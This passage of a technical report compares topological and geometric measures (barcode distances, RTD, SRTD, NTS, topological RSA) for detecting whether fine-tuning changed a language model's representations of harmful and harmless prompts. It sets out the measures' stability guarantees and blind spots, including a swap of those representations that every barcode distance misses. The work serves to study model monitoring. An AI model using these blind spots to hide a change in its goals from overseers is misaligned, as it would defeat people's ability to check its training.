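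W*q* = minimum over all matchings of (cost₁^*q* + cost₂^*q* + …)^(1/*q*)

With *q* = 1, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total cost of matching the bars in two barcodes. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, note that some versions of this distance measure the cost of a match differently, so software packages can return different values for the same barcodes.

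When the gap closes in the example, the H0 deaths change from 1, 1, 4 to 1, 1, 1. The best matching leaves the long bar unmatched, which contributes 2, and also leaves one short bar in the other barcode unmatched, which contributes 0.5. The bottleneck distance is the larger of these, 2, and the Wasserstein distance with *q* = 1 is their sum, 2.5. Matching the long bar with a short one would give 3 for both distances.

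| Change | H0 bottleneck | H0 Wasserstein (*q* = 1) | H1 bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap halved | 2 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Gap closed | 2 | 2.5 | 0.21 |
| Membership swapped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All activations × 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

The bottleneck distance is the same whether the gap halves or closes. It cannot exceed half the length of the longest bar in either barcode, because leaving every bar unmatched gives a distance no larger than that. Here it reaches this limit as soon as the gap has halved. The Wasserstein distance continues to grow, but when there are many bars, small changes can add up to a large distance. If each of 749 H0 deaths shifts by 0.01, the bottleneck distance is 0.01 and the Wasserstein distance with *q* = 1 can be as large as 7.49. A large Wasserstein distance may therefore reflect one important change or hundreds of trivial ones.

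Bars that represent the same loop can also go unmatched. The loop passes through the same four prompts before and after the gap closes, but its bar runs from 4 to 4.12 in one cloud and from 1 to 1.41 in the other. Pairing these bars would give a difference of 3, so the best matching leaves both unpaired, as if one loop had vanished and an unrelated one had appeared. *Persistent Extension and Analogous Bars* (2022) describes the same problem for clouds of different scale, where existing methods fail to match bars that intuitively represent the same feature.

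### Why swapped prompts go undetected

All the barcode distances are 0 when B and C swap positions, although this is the largest change according to CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA. A barcode doesn't record which prompt is at which location, so barcode distances can't detect a rearrangement of 750 prompts among 750 fixed locations. If fine-tuning made a model represent harmful requests exactly as it used to represent harmless ones, and vice versa, no barcode distance on the whole cloud would reveal it.

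Computing a separate barcode for each kind of prompt partly solves this problem. After the swap, the two harmful prompts are 4 units apart instead of 1, as are the two harmless ones, so both barcodes change. But the separate barcodes don't change when the gap closes, because the prompts in each pair stay 1 unit apart. Using the separate barcodes together with the barcode of the whole cloud would detect both changes, though not swaps among prompts of the same kind. Paired topological measures avoid the problem more directly by keeping the prompt labels.

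### Changes in scale

Unlike CKA and RSA, barcode distances respond to the scale of a cloud. Multiplying every activation by 1.1 lengthens every bar by 10%, which gives an H0 bottleneck distance of 0.4 in the example. Narrowing the gap between harmful and harmless prompts from 4 to 3.6 would give the same distance. A change in the length, or norm, of the activations can therefore look like a change in shape.

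The scale of activations can also differ greatly between layers. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) compared activations from ordinary prompts with those from prompts containing hidden malicious instructions. In Llama 3 8B, the average birth of a loop differed between the two sets by 0.0005 at layer 1 and by 18.3 at layer 32. A fixed threshold for raw barcode distances is therefore unlikely to work at both layers. Malhotra and colleagues also found that their barcode distances depended on scale, so they normalized them within each model to compare when the distances peaked.

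A common correction is to divide all the distances in each cloud by a typical large distance before computing the barcode. Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Topology Divergence*, use the 0.9 quantile, the distance that 90% of pairs do not exceed. This cancels a uniform change in scale. But Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, describe this correction as heuristic and argue that it cannot remove every effect of scale when the clouds come from very different settings.

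The correction can also change which part of a cloud appears to have moved. In the example, the 0.9 quantile is 4.12 before fine-tuning and 1.41 after the gap closes. Dividing by it changes the H0 deaths before fine-tuning from 1, 1, 4 to 0.24, 0.24, 0.97, and those after from 1, 1, 1 to 0.71, 0.71, 0.71. The distances within each pair appear to have nearly tripled, although they have not changed. Reporting both raw and normalized distances, along with the average norm of the activations, would make such effects easier to recognize.

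### Turning barcodes into vectors

Barcodes are awkward to use in statistics because they can contain different numbers of bars, and a set of them may not have a unique average. Researchers therefore often convert barcodes into vectors or functions, which they can average or use to train a classifier.

A persistence landscape turns each bar into a tent-shaped function that rises from zero at birth to half the bar's length at the midpoint, then falls back to zero at death:

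*f*(*t*) = max(0, min(*t* − birth, death − *t*))

The first function in the landscape gives the height of the highest tent at each *t*, the second gives the height of the next highest, and so on. In the example, the long H0 bar produces a tent of height 2. Closing the gap replaces it with a tent of height 0.5 that ends at *t* = 1. The two landscapes differ most at *t* = 2, where the difference is 2. In this example, that equals the bottleneck distance.

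A persistence image plots each bar by its birth and length, places a small bell-shaped curve at each point, and adds up the curves over a grid of pixels. The curves are usually weighted so that longer bars count for more. *Higher-Order Network Structure Inference* (2025) describes weights proportional to length as a common choice, but it is not always the best one. Adams and colleagues cite a study of brain arteries in which bars of medium length best predicted a person's age. In their own tests on synthetic shapes, persistence images classified about as well as barcode distances or better, and took much less time to compute.

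Persistence entropy is a single number that measures how evenly a barcode's total length is spread over its bars. If *p* is a bar's share of the total length, the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all bars. The H0 bars in the example have an entropy of 0.87 before fine-tuning, 1.04 when the gap is halved and 1.10 when it closes. Multiplying all activations by 1.1 leaves the entropy unchanged, since every share stays the same.

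Fay and colleagues combine several such statistics into a summary of 41 numbers. Thirty-five of these are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles of the H0 deaths and of the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios of the H1 bars. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their entropy, computed separately for H0 and H1. Malhotra and colleagues use the same summary to follow fine-tuning.

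A uniform change in scale leaves only 11 of the 41 numbers unchanged: the seven statistics on ratios, the two bar counts and the two entropies. One of these, the number of H0 bars, normally depends only on the number of prompts. Many of the 41 numbers are also redundant. When Fay and colleagues removed those that correlated strongly with others in Mistral 7B, only four to nine remained at each layer they studied.

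These summaries are all computed from the barcode, so they cannot detect the swap either. Wang and Hu make the same point about landscapes and images, which treat each diagram as an unordered collection.

### Computing cost

Cluster bars take little computation because they require only the pairwise distances and a minimum spanning tree. Finding loops takes much more because it can involve every triangle. A cloud of 750 prompts has about 70 million possible triangles, and one of 4,096 has about 11.4 billion. The number of coordinates matters only when computing the distances.

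Specialized software makes the calculation practical for moderately large clouds. Malhotra and colleagues used *Ripser* (2019), a program for computing Vietoris–Rips barcodes, and Fay and colleagues used the version for graphics processors described in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020). Fay's group found that each barcode took about 37 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory with 4,096 points. They computed 128 barcodes for each of five layers in six models, which took about five hours on four A100 processors. Their full datasets were too large, so they used random samples. *Computation of degree-1 persistent homology on larger point-clouds* (2023) reduces the amount of computation by finding the loops from a smaller version of the filtration.

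## How can topology be compared prompt by prompt?

Paired topological measures match points by prompt, so they can detect the membership swap that barcode distances miss. Like barcode distances, they follow clusters and loops as a distance threshold rises, but they also test whether the same prompts join at the same threshold in both clouds. Most build on representation topology divergence (RTD), which Barannikov and colleagues introduced in 2022.

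### RTD: how long clusters stay apart

RTD starts from two tables of pairwise distances between prompts, one per checkpoint, and builds a third by taking the smaller of the two distances for each pair. The graph built from this table links two prompts once the threshold reaches their distance in either checkpoint, so clusters join at the same threshold as in each checkpoint's own graph, or at a lower one.

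The next step is to compare the combined graph with one of the two clouds, such as the one from before fine-tuning. A bar opens when two clusters join in the combined graph but are still separate in that cloud, and closes when they join in the cloud too. In the four-prompt example, closing the gap puts the harmful pair 1 unit from the harmless pair. The pairs join at a threshold of 1 in the combined graph and at 4 in the original cloud, so the bar runs from 1 to 4. *Learning Topology-Preserving Data Representations* (Trofimov, Cherniavskii and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with seven points and four bars. One bar is only 0.04 long, because point 4 joins points 3, 6 and 7 at 0.53 in the combined graph and at 0.57 in the first cloud.

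Standard software can find these bars by using an enlarged graph. In its simplest form, this graph connects every prompt to a common hub by a link of length zero. When the combined graph links two prompts, they form a loop with the hub. The loop fills in once the same two prompts are connected in the original cloud, directly or through other prompts. RTD normally uses the H1 bars of the enlarged graph because differences between clusters appear there as loops. A loop among the prompts also adds a bar if it exists in the combined graph but not yet in the original cloud.

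RTD is the total length of the bars. For the closed gap, the clusters contribute 3. The square formed by the four prompts appears at 1 and fills at 1.41, which adds 0.41 for a total of 3.41. Comparing the combined graph with the cloud after fine-tuning gives 0, because every distance in that cloud is already the smaller of the two. Barannikov and colleagues usually average the two directions. The average here is 1.71, which doesn't show that fine-tuning only brought prompts closer together.

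If RTD is zero in both directions and in every dimension, the two clouds have identical barcodes, and the same prompts form the same features. If fine-tuning moved every prompt to a single point, RTD's bars would be the ordinary barcode of the original cloud. RTD is not strictly a distance, because the RTD between two clouds can be larger than the sum of the RTDs that link them through a third. Barannikov and colleagues checked triples of word embeddings from 90 small language models and found no such violation in 97% of them. Trofimov and colleagues prove a stability guarantee for RTD's barcode.

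### RTD-lite and SRTD: differences between spanning trees

RTD-lite keeps only the clusters. Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, prove that the total length of the cluster bars is the difference between two spanning-tree lengths:

RTD-lite(X, Y) = MST(X) − MST(min)

Here MST is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, and "min" is the table of smaller distances. Before fine-tuning, the tree has links of 1, 1 and 4, for a total of 6. After the gap closes, the total is 3, the same as for the combined graph. RTD-lite is therefore 6 − 3 = 3 in one direction and 3 − 3 = 0 in the other.

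When B and C swap positions, each cloud still has a tree of length 6. Sides A–B and C–D are short before the swap, and A–C and B–D are short after it, so all four have length 1 in the combined graph. Its tree therefore has length 3, and RTD-lite is 3 in both directions.

Wang and Hu add a table of the larger distances, whose graph links two prompts only when both clouds do. Their symmetric version, SRTD, compares this stricter graph with the combined one, so it needs no averaging over directions. The version that uses only clusters is

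SRTD-lite(X, Y) = MST(max) − MST(min)

For the closed gap, SRTD-lite is 6 − 3 = 3. For the swap, it is 12 − 3 = 9, because all four sides of the rectangle have length 4 in the stricter graph. Wang and Hu prove an inequality which implies that SRTD-lite is always at least twice the averaged RTD-lite.

| Change | RTD (before / after) | RTD-lite (before / after) | SRTD-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap halved | 2.24 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 |
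| Gap closed | 3.41 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 3 |
| Membership swapped | 6 / 6 | 3 / 3 | 9 |
| All activations × 1.1 | 0 / 0.72 | 0 / 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first value in each pair comes from comparing the combined graph with the cloud from before the change, and the second comes from comparing it with the cloud from after the change.

These values use raw distances. The published methods first apply the 0.9-quantile correction, which would reduce the last row to zero. It would also change RTD-lite for the closed gap to 0.26 and 0.93. The larger value would then be in the other direction, because scaling makes the distances within each pair appear to have grown. SRTD-lite would become 1.19 for the closed gap and 2.18 for the swap. The two directions are therefore easiest to interpret with raw distances.

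RTD-lite also takes much less compute than RTD. Tulchinskii and colleagues compared two sets of representations of 50,000 images in 3.75 minutes with RTD-lite and 36 minutes with CKA, while RTD ran out of memory. CKA was fast on small samples, so RTD-lite's speed advantage over CKA matters mainly for large ones. Researchers usually compute RTD on 500 randomly drawn inputs and average the results of about ten draws.

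### NTS: the order in which clusters join

The values of RTD and its variants have no upper limit and tend to grow with the number of prompts. To make scores comparable, Wang and Hu propose normalized topological similarity (NTS), which ranges from −1 to 1. One version, NTS-E, takes every pair of prompts linked in either cloud's minimum spanning tree, ranks these pairs by distance in each cloud, and computes Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. With 750 prompts, it uses at most 1,498 pairs, a small fraction of those that RSA compares. A second version, NTS-M, replaces the distance between two prompts with the threshold at which they first belong to the same cluster.

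For the membership swap, NTS is −1, its lowest possible value, because the rectangle's short sides have become long and its long sides short, which exactly reverses the ranking. For the halved gap, NTS is 1, as if nothing had changed. It is still 1 if the harmful pair moves to 1.01 units from the harmless pair. NTS is undefined at exactly 1 unit, where all the links are the same length, and is −1 at half a unit.

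With only four prompts, NTS can take few values, so a real cloud would not show such a sudden jump. But NTS would probably still be insensitive to the gap. If 750 prompts form two tight groups, one link of the spanning tree crosses the gap between them, and the other 748 lie within the groups. As long as the crossing link is longer than the others, it stays last in the ranking. Fine-tuning could therefore bring harmful prompts much closer to harmless ones with little effect on NTS.

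### Topological RSA

Topological RSA lies between RSA, which compares all pairwise distances, and a purely topological comparison, which considers only which prompts are neighbors. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, transform each distance *d* using a lower threshold *l* and an upper threshold *u*:

- 0 if *d* is at most *l*
- (*d* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*) if *d* is between *l* and *u*
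- 1 if *d* is at least *u*

The analysis then continues as in RSA, with the transformed distances in place of the originals. Setting *l* to zero and *u* to the largest distance gives ordinary RSA. Setting the two thresholds close together keeps little information beyond which inputs are neighbors. The thresholds are useful because noise can dominate very small distances, and differences among very large ones may matter little when the network already distinguishes those inputs.

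In the four-prompt example, thresholds of 1 and 4 turn the short sides of the original rectangle into 0 and all other distances into 1. Correlating the transformed distances gives 0.98 when the gap halves, 0.50 when it closes and −0.50 after the swap. RSA gave 1.00, 0.87 and 0.50. Topological RSA responds more strongly to all three changes, but only because the thresholds bracket the gap. If both thresholds were below 1, every distance would become 1 and the score would be undefined. Lin and Kriegeskorte choose thresholds by percentile instead of in fixed units.

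Their experiments do not show that the transformation improves on RSA. In one, they used brain scans of 24 people looking at 62 images. They tried to identify which of eight brain regions a person's data came from, using the other people's data. The best thresholds were the 40th and 65th percentiles, but settings that emphasized topology and settings that emphasized geometry did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.43). Settings that considered only the closest neighbors did worse than either. In the other, they identified layers across ten copies of an image classifier. The topological and geometric settings again performed similarly at low noise, but the geometric ones did better at high noise. Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological RSA matched ordinary RSA while using much less information.

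They also describe a variant that measures the shortest path between two inputs through a chain of neighbors. It can easily distinguish a figure eight that crosses itself from one whose strands narrowly miss each other, even though the ordinary distances are nearly the same. But the shortest path depends on which other inputs are in the set, so adding or removing prompts could change the score. Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, add persistent homology to RSA and suggest using their method alongside ordinary RSA.

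### Tests on artificial clouds

Barannikov and colleagues first tested RTD on point clouds whose structure they controlled. They drew 300 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, divided them into 2 to 12 clusters, and moved the clusters onto a circle of radius 10. They compared each version with the original single cluster. A good measure of difference should increase with the number of clusters. In a second test, they arranged 500 points in one to five concentric rings and compared each arrangement with the five-ring one.

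The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each measure and the number of clusters or rings. Tulchinskii and colleagues later added RTD-lite. IMD is an unpaired measure of a cloud's shape.

| Measure | Clusters | Rings |
|---|---|---|
| RTD | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| RTD-lite | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| CKA | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| IMD | 0.43 | 0.8 |

RTD ranked the clusters perfectly, and CKA hardly tracked them. Replacing linear CKA with a nonlinear version did not help. But these tests vary the kind of structure that topological measures are built to detect, so they indicate little about how the measures would compare on a fine-tuned model. IMD also did as well as RTD on the rings without using the pairing of points.

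RTD-lite ranked the clouds in exactly the reverse order, giving the smallest difference where there were the most clusters. Tulchinskii and colleagues explain that many clusters on a circle start to resemble a single cluster again. If the clusters are evenly spaced, neighbors are 20 units apart when there are two and about 5 when there are twelve. They count the result as a success because the correlation is strong, even though its sign is reversed. But someone monitoring an unfamiliar model would see RTD-lite fall and conclude that the clouds had become more alike.

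Wang and Hu found the same reversal when they repeated the cluster test, whereas SRTD, SRTD-lite and NTS all changed in the expected direction. They conclude that a reliable measure needs the table of larger distances as well as the table of smaller ones. They also found that RTD differed greatly between its two directions, by 13.1 with two clusters and 7.7 with twelve.

### Tests against models' predictions

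Barannikov and colleagues also tested whether RTD tracks changes in a model's predictions. They trained two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and compared the representations after each epoch with those at the end of training. They correlated these differences with disagreement, the share of images that the earlier and final versions of the network labeled differently, adjusted for the error rate.

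| Experiment | RTD | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Training VGG-11 | 0.976 | 0.818 |
| Training ResNet-20 | 0.971 | 0.924 |
| Fine-tuning ResNet-20, images from the old task | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning ResNet-20, images from the new task | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The last two rows come from a network trained to recognize 100 kinds of image and then fine-tuned on a different set of ten. RTD correlated more strongly with disagreement than CKA did in every row, though the difference was small on the new task. All the correlations are high partly because representations and predictions both change steadily during training, so almost any measure that follows this progress would correlate with disagreement. The difference between RTD and CKA is therefore more informative than the size of either correlation.

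CKA correlated better than RTD with the error rate, as opposed to disagreement. During fine-tuning, CKA's correlation with the error rate was 0.99 on images from the old task and 0.73 on images from the new one, while RTD's was 0.90 and 0.60. Barannikov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they distorted a network's input images in eight ways, including blurring and rotation. RTD correlated better with disagreement for all eight distortions, and CKA correlated better with the error rate for seven.

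Disagreement is probably the more relevant quantity for detecting a change of goals, since a model can become more willing to answer harmful requests without making more errors on ordinary tasks. However, disagreement counts every changed label equally, so RTD could correlate highly with it without distinguishing a changed refusal from a changed guess about a blurry photograph.

### Comparing layers

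Another common test compares the layers of networks that differ only in their random starting point. Each layer should be most similar to the same layer in another network. Tulchinskii and colleagues ran this test on ten copies of an image classifier. RTD and RTD-lite each matched 98% of the layers correctly, and CKA matched 96%.

Wang and Hu compared the similarity between all layers across the 45 pairs formed by ten small eight-layer networks. According to CKA, RSA and NTS, neighboring layers were the most similar, and similarity declined smoothly as layers got farther apart. RTD, RTD-lite and SRTD-lite gave irregular maps. For example, the eighth layer could appear closer to the first than to the fourth. This is compatible with the earlier layer-matching result, because matching only requires the correct layer to be the closest. Wang and Hu attribute the irregularities to the lack of a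 common scale and to the rough correction by the 0.9 quantile. For the same reason, a larger RTD at layer 20 than at layer 10 is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed layer 20 more.

The topological measures did have one advantage. NTS and the RTD family showed a sharp break at the final pooling layer, where the network stops extracting local features and combines them over the whole image. CKA did not show this break.

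Tulchinskii and colleagues used RTD-lite to compare Llama-2-7B with its fine-tuned chat version on 1,000 texts and 1,000 dialogues. They treated each token within an input as a point, so the results describe how words are arranged within a passage, not how prompts are arranged. Texts and dialogues gave similar scores up to layer 15 of 32. The scores then diverged, and from layer 24 onward they differed by more than two standard deviations. Tulchinskii and colleagues take this as support for the idea that fine-tuning mainly changes the later layers. But part of this difference may come from length, because the texts averaged 320 tokens and the dialogues 181, and RTD-lite adds up one bar per link.

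### Tracing a model's ancestry

Wang and Hu's largest test covered 17 language models, including members of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and InternLM families. They compared the models' last-token activations at layer 6 on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer incorrectly. Outside the Llama family, most CKA scores were above 0.8, whether or not the models were related. NTS scores varied more and separated the families more clearly.

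One of the models was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 made by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. CKA between this model and the Qwen2.5 family was surprisingly low, while NTS-E was high. Wang and Hu conclude that distillation changed the distances between prompts but largely preserved the order in which clusters join.

Two choices may have favored NTS. Wang and Hu selected layer 6 because it distinguished the models best. They also standardized the activations before computing NTS, and without this step NTS scores were unexpectedly low, especially for the Llama models. They do not describe the same step for CKA, so some of NTS's advantage may come from standardization.

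SRTD-lite gave a very different result for the distilled model, putting it at a distance of 80 from its Qwen parent. Two unrelated models, InternLM2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, were only 47 apart. A few long bars can strongly affect such totals, which Wang and Hu regard as a weakness. With another set of prompts, a single bar dominated the score.

These long bars can still be useful because each one starts with a link between two particular prompts. The three longest bars for the distilled model came from these pairs:

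| Bar length | What the two prompts asked | Answer in both prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.602 | Which relatives people may not marry in Canada and in the UK | Parents or grandparents |
| 0.593 | Who rings the bells of Notre Dame, and whom Leonardo DiCaprio is dating | No comment |
| 0.560 | What makes the Earth unique, and what makes the Solar System unique | Not unique in its basic physical properties |

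The two prompts in each pair end with the same or nearly the same answer. Since the activations come from the last token, one model may group these prompts by answer more strongly than the other does. This is a specific difference to investigate, but nothing in these examples suggests a change of goals. Wang and Hu recommend SRTD-lite for this kind of diagnosis and NTS for an overall score.

A score that stays high through distillation is well suited to tracing which model descends from which, but it may miss a change of goals for the same reason. Distillation can alter a model's behavior considerably, and in Tsatsos's study it also rotated the safety direction. If NTS stays high through such training, a high NTS after other fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model's values or refusals are unchanged. This is an inference, since Wang and Hu did not test NTS on models whose goals had changed.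 A change that reversed the order of many clusters, as the membership swap does, would lower the score.

A model can also start to use the same representation differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. From the middle layers onward, post-training mainly affected the positions after the input text. A comparison of only the input text's tokens could therefore show little change even if the model had learned to answer differently.

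When computed from the usual distances between prompts, RTD, NTS and topological RSA are also as insensitive as the standard measures to how individual neurons are organized. Bertram and colleagues found that, in recordings from animals' visual systems, RSA and CKA stayed near their maximum when computed from a random 5% of the neurons. They did not test RTD or NTS.

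## Which measures have stability guarantees, and what do these promise?

A stability guarantee is a theorem that bounds how much a measure can change when the data change by a given amount. Without one, a negligible change in the activations could make the distance between two checkpoints jump, which would make that distance hard to interpret. The bottleneck distance between barcodes and Procrustes distance both have strong guarantees. Several other measures have weaker guarantees, or guarantees that cover a barcode but not the score computed from it. Rank-based scores such as RSA and NTS have no stability guarantee.

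### The bottleneck theorem

Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2007), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved the classical result. It concerns a function *f* that assigns a number to every point of a space. As a threshold rises, the region where *f* is below the threshold grows, and a barcode records the clusters, loops and holes that appear and disappear in it. If *g* is another function on the same space, then

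bottleneck distance between the barcodes of *f* and *g* ≤ largest value of |*f* − *g*|

The conditions are mild. The space must be one that can be built from points, segments, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The functions must be continuous and "tame", meaning that the number of clusters and holes is finite at every threshold and that they change at only finitely many thresholds.

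For a list of prompts, the space consists of all the pairs, triangles and larger groups that the prompts can form. The function assigns each group the largest distance between any two of its members, which is the threshold at which the group fills in. If fine-tuning changes no pairwise distance by more than ε, then no group's threshold changes by more than ε, so the bottleneck distance between the two barcodes is at most ε.

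*Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams* (Skraba and Turner, 2020) gives a short proof for finite cases like this one. The proof moves every threshold steadily from its old value to its new one. As long as the order of the thresholds stays the same, each bar starts when one particular group fills in and ends when another does, so its ends move only as far as those groups' thresholds. When two thresholds cross, bars can exchange groups, but the thresholds are equal at that moment, so no bar jumps. There are finitely many crossings, and each end moves by at most ε in total between them.

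The four-prompt example agrees with the theorem:

| Change | Largest change in a pairwise distance | H0 bottleneck | H1 bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap halved | 2 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Gap closed | 3 | 2 | 0.21 |
| Membership swapped | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All activations × 1.1 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0.07 |

Halving the gap gives a distance equal to the bound, so no smaller bound could hold for every cloud. For the swap, the bound is 3 but the distance is 0.

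The theorem also gives a lower bound on how far activations moved. If the bottleneck distance is 2, fine-tuning changed at least one pairwise distance by 2 or more. At least one activation must then have moved by 1 or more, since two activations that each move by less than 1 cannot change the distance between them by 2. A large barcode distance therefore cannot come from tiny perturbations, although it may still come from general drift.

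One weakness of the bound is that it depends on the single largest change. If one prompt's representation moves 50 units and the other 749 don't move, the bound can be as high as 50. Skraba and Turner say such bounds are often very pessimistic when the data contain outliers.

### Clouds of different sizes

The argument so far assumes that both clouds contain the same prompts. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, prove a version for Vietoris–Rips barcodes that does not need this assumption:

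bottleneck distance ≤ 2 × Gromov–Hausdorff distance

The Gromov–Hausdorff distance compares two point clouds by matching their points. Each point must have at least one partner in the other cloud and may have several. The distortion of a matching is the largest difference between a distance in one cloud and the distance between the corresponding partners in the other. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is half the smallest distortion of any matching. It depends only on distances within each cloud, so the clouds can have different numbers of coordinates, such as 4,096 and 5,120, and different numbers of prompts.

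The proof starts from a matching of prompts with distortion ε. If some prompts in the first cloud all lie within *t* of one another, their partners in the second all lie within *t* + ε. Every link and triangle present in the first cloud at threshold *t* therefore has a counterpart in the second by *t* + ε, and the same holds in the other direction. A loop that is open in the first cloud at *t* and still open at *t* + 2ε must also be open in the second at *t* + ε, because if it had filled in there, it would have filled in in the first cloud by *t* + 2ε. Long-lasting features of one cloud therefore also exist in the other. A general algebraic theorem then shows that the bars of the two clouds can be matched so that paired endpoints differ by at most ε and any unmatched bar is no longer than 2ε.

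Chazal and colleagues extend the result from finite clouds to infinite ones that finite samples can approximate at every resolution. They also point out that the proof does not use the triangle inequality. The guarantee therefore covers cosine dissimilarity, which is common in work on language models but is not a true distance. In that case, the bound is in the same units as the dissimilarity.

For the membership swap, the matching with the least distortion pairs each prompt with the prompt now in its old position. This distortion is 0, so by the stability theorem, the bottleneck distance is also 0 and the measure does not detect the change.

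### Wasserstein distances

The Wasserstein distance adds up the costs of all the bars, so a bound on it must take account of how many bars can move. Skraba and Turner prove that

W*q* ≤ (sum of |*f* − *g*|^*q* over all groups)^(1/*q*)

As *q* approaches infinity, this becomes the bottleneck theorem. For *q* = 1 or 2, the right-hand side can be very large, because changing one distance can change the thresholds of many triangles.

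A more useful bound would depend on how far the points move. Skraba and Turner obtain one of the form

W*q* ≤ *C*^(1/*q*) × (sum of the *q*-th powers of the distances that the points move)^(1/*q*)

*C* limits how many bar ends can shift when a single point moves. For clusters, *C* depends only on the number of coordinates. The same is true of loops in a plane, but Skraba and Turner give counterexamples in three or more dimensions, where no single constant works for clouds of every size. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so the constant for their loops has to grow with the number of points. For loops in clouds of up to 750 points, with *q* = 1, Skraba and Turner's formula gives a constant of about 159 billion. The real changes are presumably far smaller, but a bound that large doesn't rule out any change of practical interest.

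An older Wasserstein theorem covers functions that change at a limited rate, but only when *q* is at least as large as the dimension of the space. Skraba and Turner show why with a surface covered in small tents. Suppose that a square with sides of 1 holds a grid of 2,500 tents, each 0.01 high and 0.02 wide. Each tent produces a bar of length 0.01, for a total length of 25. With tents 0.001 high and 0.002 wide, there are 250,000 bars with a total length of 250, so a disturbance ten times smaller produces a total ten times larger. The sum of the squared lengths is 0.25 in both cases, which is why *q* = 2 is large enough for a two-dimensional surface. A ten-dimensional space would need *q* = 10 or more.

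Skraba and Turner call this theorem one of the "most misunderstood and miscited results" in topological data analysis. Common mistakes include using it with *q* = 1 or 2 on high-dimensional data and applying it to Vietoris–Rips barcodes, which it does not cover. A study that cites a general stability theorem to justify a Wasserstein distance between activation clouds may therefore have no useful guarantee.

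The same problem affects persistence images. They add up one contribution per bar, and guarantees for such summaries are usually bounds in terms of the Wasserstein distance with *q* = 1. Persistence landscapes are safer when compared by height. Moving both ends of a bar by at most ε changes the height of its tent by at most ε at any point, so the largest difference between two landscapes cannot exceed the bottleneck distance.

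### Counting and averaging bars

A barcode can gain or lose hundreds of very short bars while moving very little in bottleneck distance. In an extreme case given by Chazal and colleagues, two parallel line segments, each 1 unit long and 1 unit apart, have infinitely many independent loops only at a threshold of exactly 1.

In a finite version, 750 prompts lie on the two segments, 375 evenly spaced on each. At a threshold of 1, each prompt links to the one directly opposite, which creates 374 loops. Diagonal links fill all of them at a threshold of 1.0000036. Sliding one segment sideways by half the spacing between prompts, about 0.0013, removes all 374 bars. Each prompt is then equally far from two prompts on the other segment, so both links form at the same threshold and immediately complete a triangle.

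This is a problem for the 41-number summary that Malhotra and colleagues used on fine-tuned models, since it includes the number of H1 bars and their mean and median lengths. If a cloud has one H1 bar of length 1 and gains 374 bars of almost no length, the mean length falls from 1 to 0.0027 and the median falls almost to 0. The maximum length can change by at most twice the bottleneck distance. Ignoring bars below a chosen length would remove the 374 short ones, but a bar close to the cutoff could still cross it after a tiny change.

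### RTD: a stable barcode and an unbounded sum

Trofimov and colleagues prove that the bottleneck guarantee also holds for the RTD barcode. If no distance in either checkpoint's table changes by more than ε, the barcode moves by a bottleneck distance of at most ε. RTD's combined graph uses the smaller of the two distances for each pair, and this minimum cannot change by more than ε if neither distance does. So no link in RTD's enlarged graph changes by more than ε, and the ordinary theorem applies. The same argument works for SRTD, which also uses the larger of the two distances.

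A similar bound applies to the bars in a single comparison. If the two checkpoints' distances differ by at most ε, every link in the combined graph also appears in the original cloud by the time the distance threshold has risen by another ε, so each bar is at most ε long. In the four-prompt example, the largest difference when the gap closes is 3, and the longest bar runs from 1 to 4.

RTD is the sum of the bar lengths. Trofimov and colleagues prove that it is continuous. However, small contributions add up, as they do in the Wasserstein distance, and the bound grows with the number of bars. A threshold chosen for 100 prompts therefore does not carry over to 750. Trofimov and colleagues also bound the expected change in the barcode for random samples, using an average difference between distances instead of the largest, but this bound grows in proportion to the sample size.

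Dividing the distances by the 0.9 quantile also makes the bound apply to the divided distances, which can change even where the original distances do not.

Some scores based on spanning trees are discontinuous. Trofimov and colleagues give an example for TopoAE, an earlier method that compares two clouds along the links of each cloud's tree. In the first cloud, points 1 and 2 form one tight pair and points 3 and 4 form another, about 1,000 units away. The tree needs one link across the gap, and several candidates have nearly the same length. In the second cloud, point 3 is close to points 1 and 2 instead. If the first cloud's tree uses the link from 1 to 4, which is about 1,000 long in both clouds, the squared difference is about 0.01. Moving point 3 slightly in the first cloud can make its tree use the link from 2 to 3 instead, which raises the squared difference to about a million. The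 jump occurs because a small movement can change which prompts the tree links, even though it barely changes the tree's link lengths.

### Rank-based scores

NTS also depends on which prompts the trees link, because it ranks only those pairs. Wang and Hu prove that one version, NTS-M, equals 1 exactly when the compared pairs join in the same order in both clouds, with the same ties. They also prove that NTS-M equals 1 whenever NTS-E does, though the converse does not always hold. Neither theorem bounds how far a score can fall when the distances change slightly.

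No bound in terms of the largest distance change is possible, as three prompts are enough to show:

| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| A–C | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| B–C | 1.02 | 1.00 |

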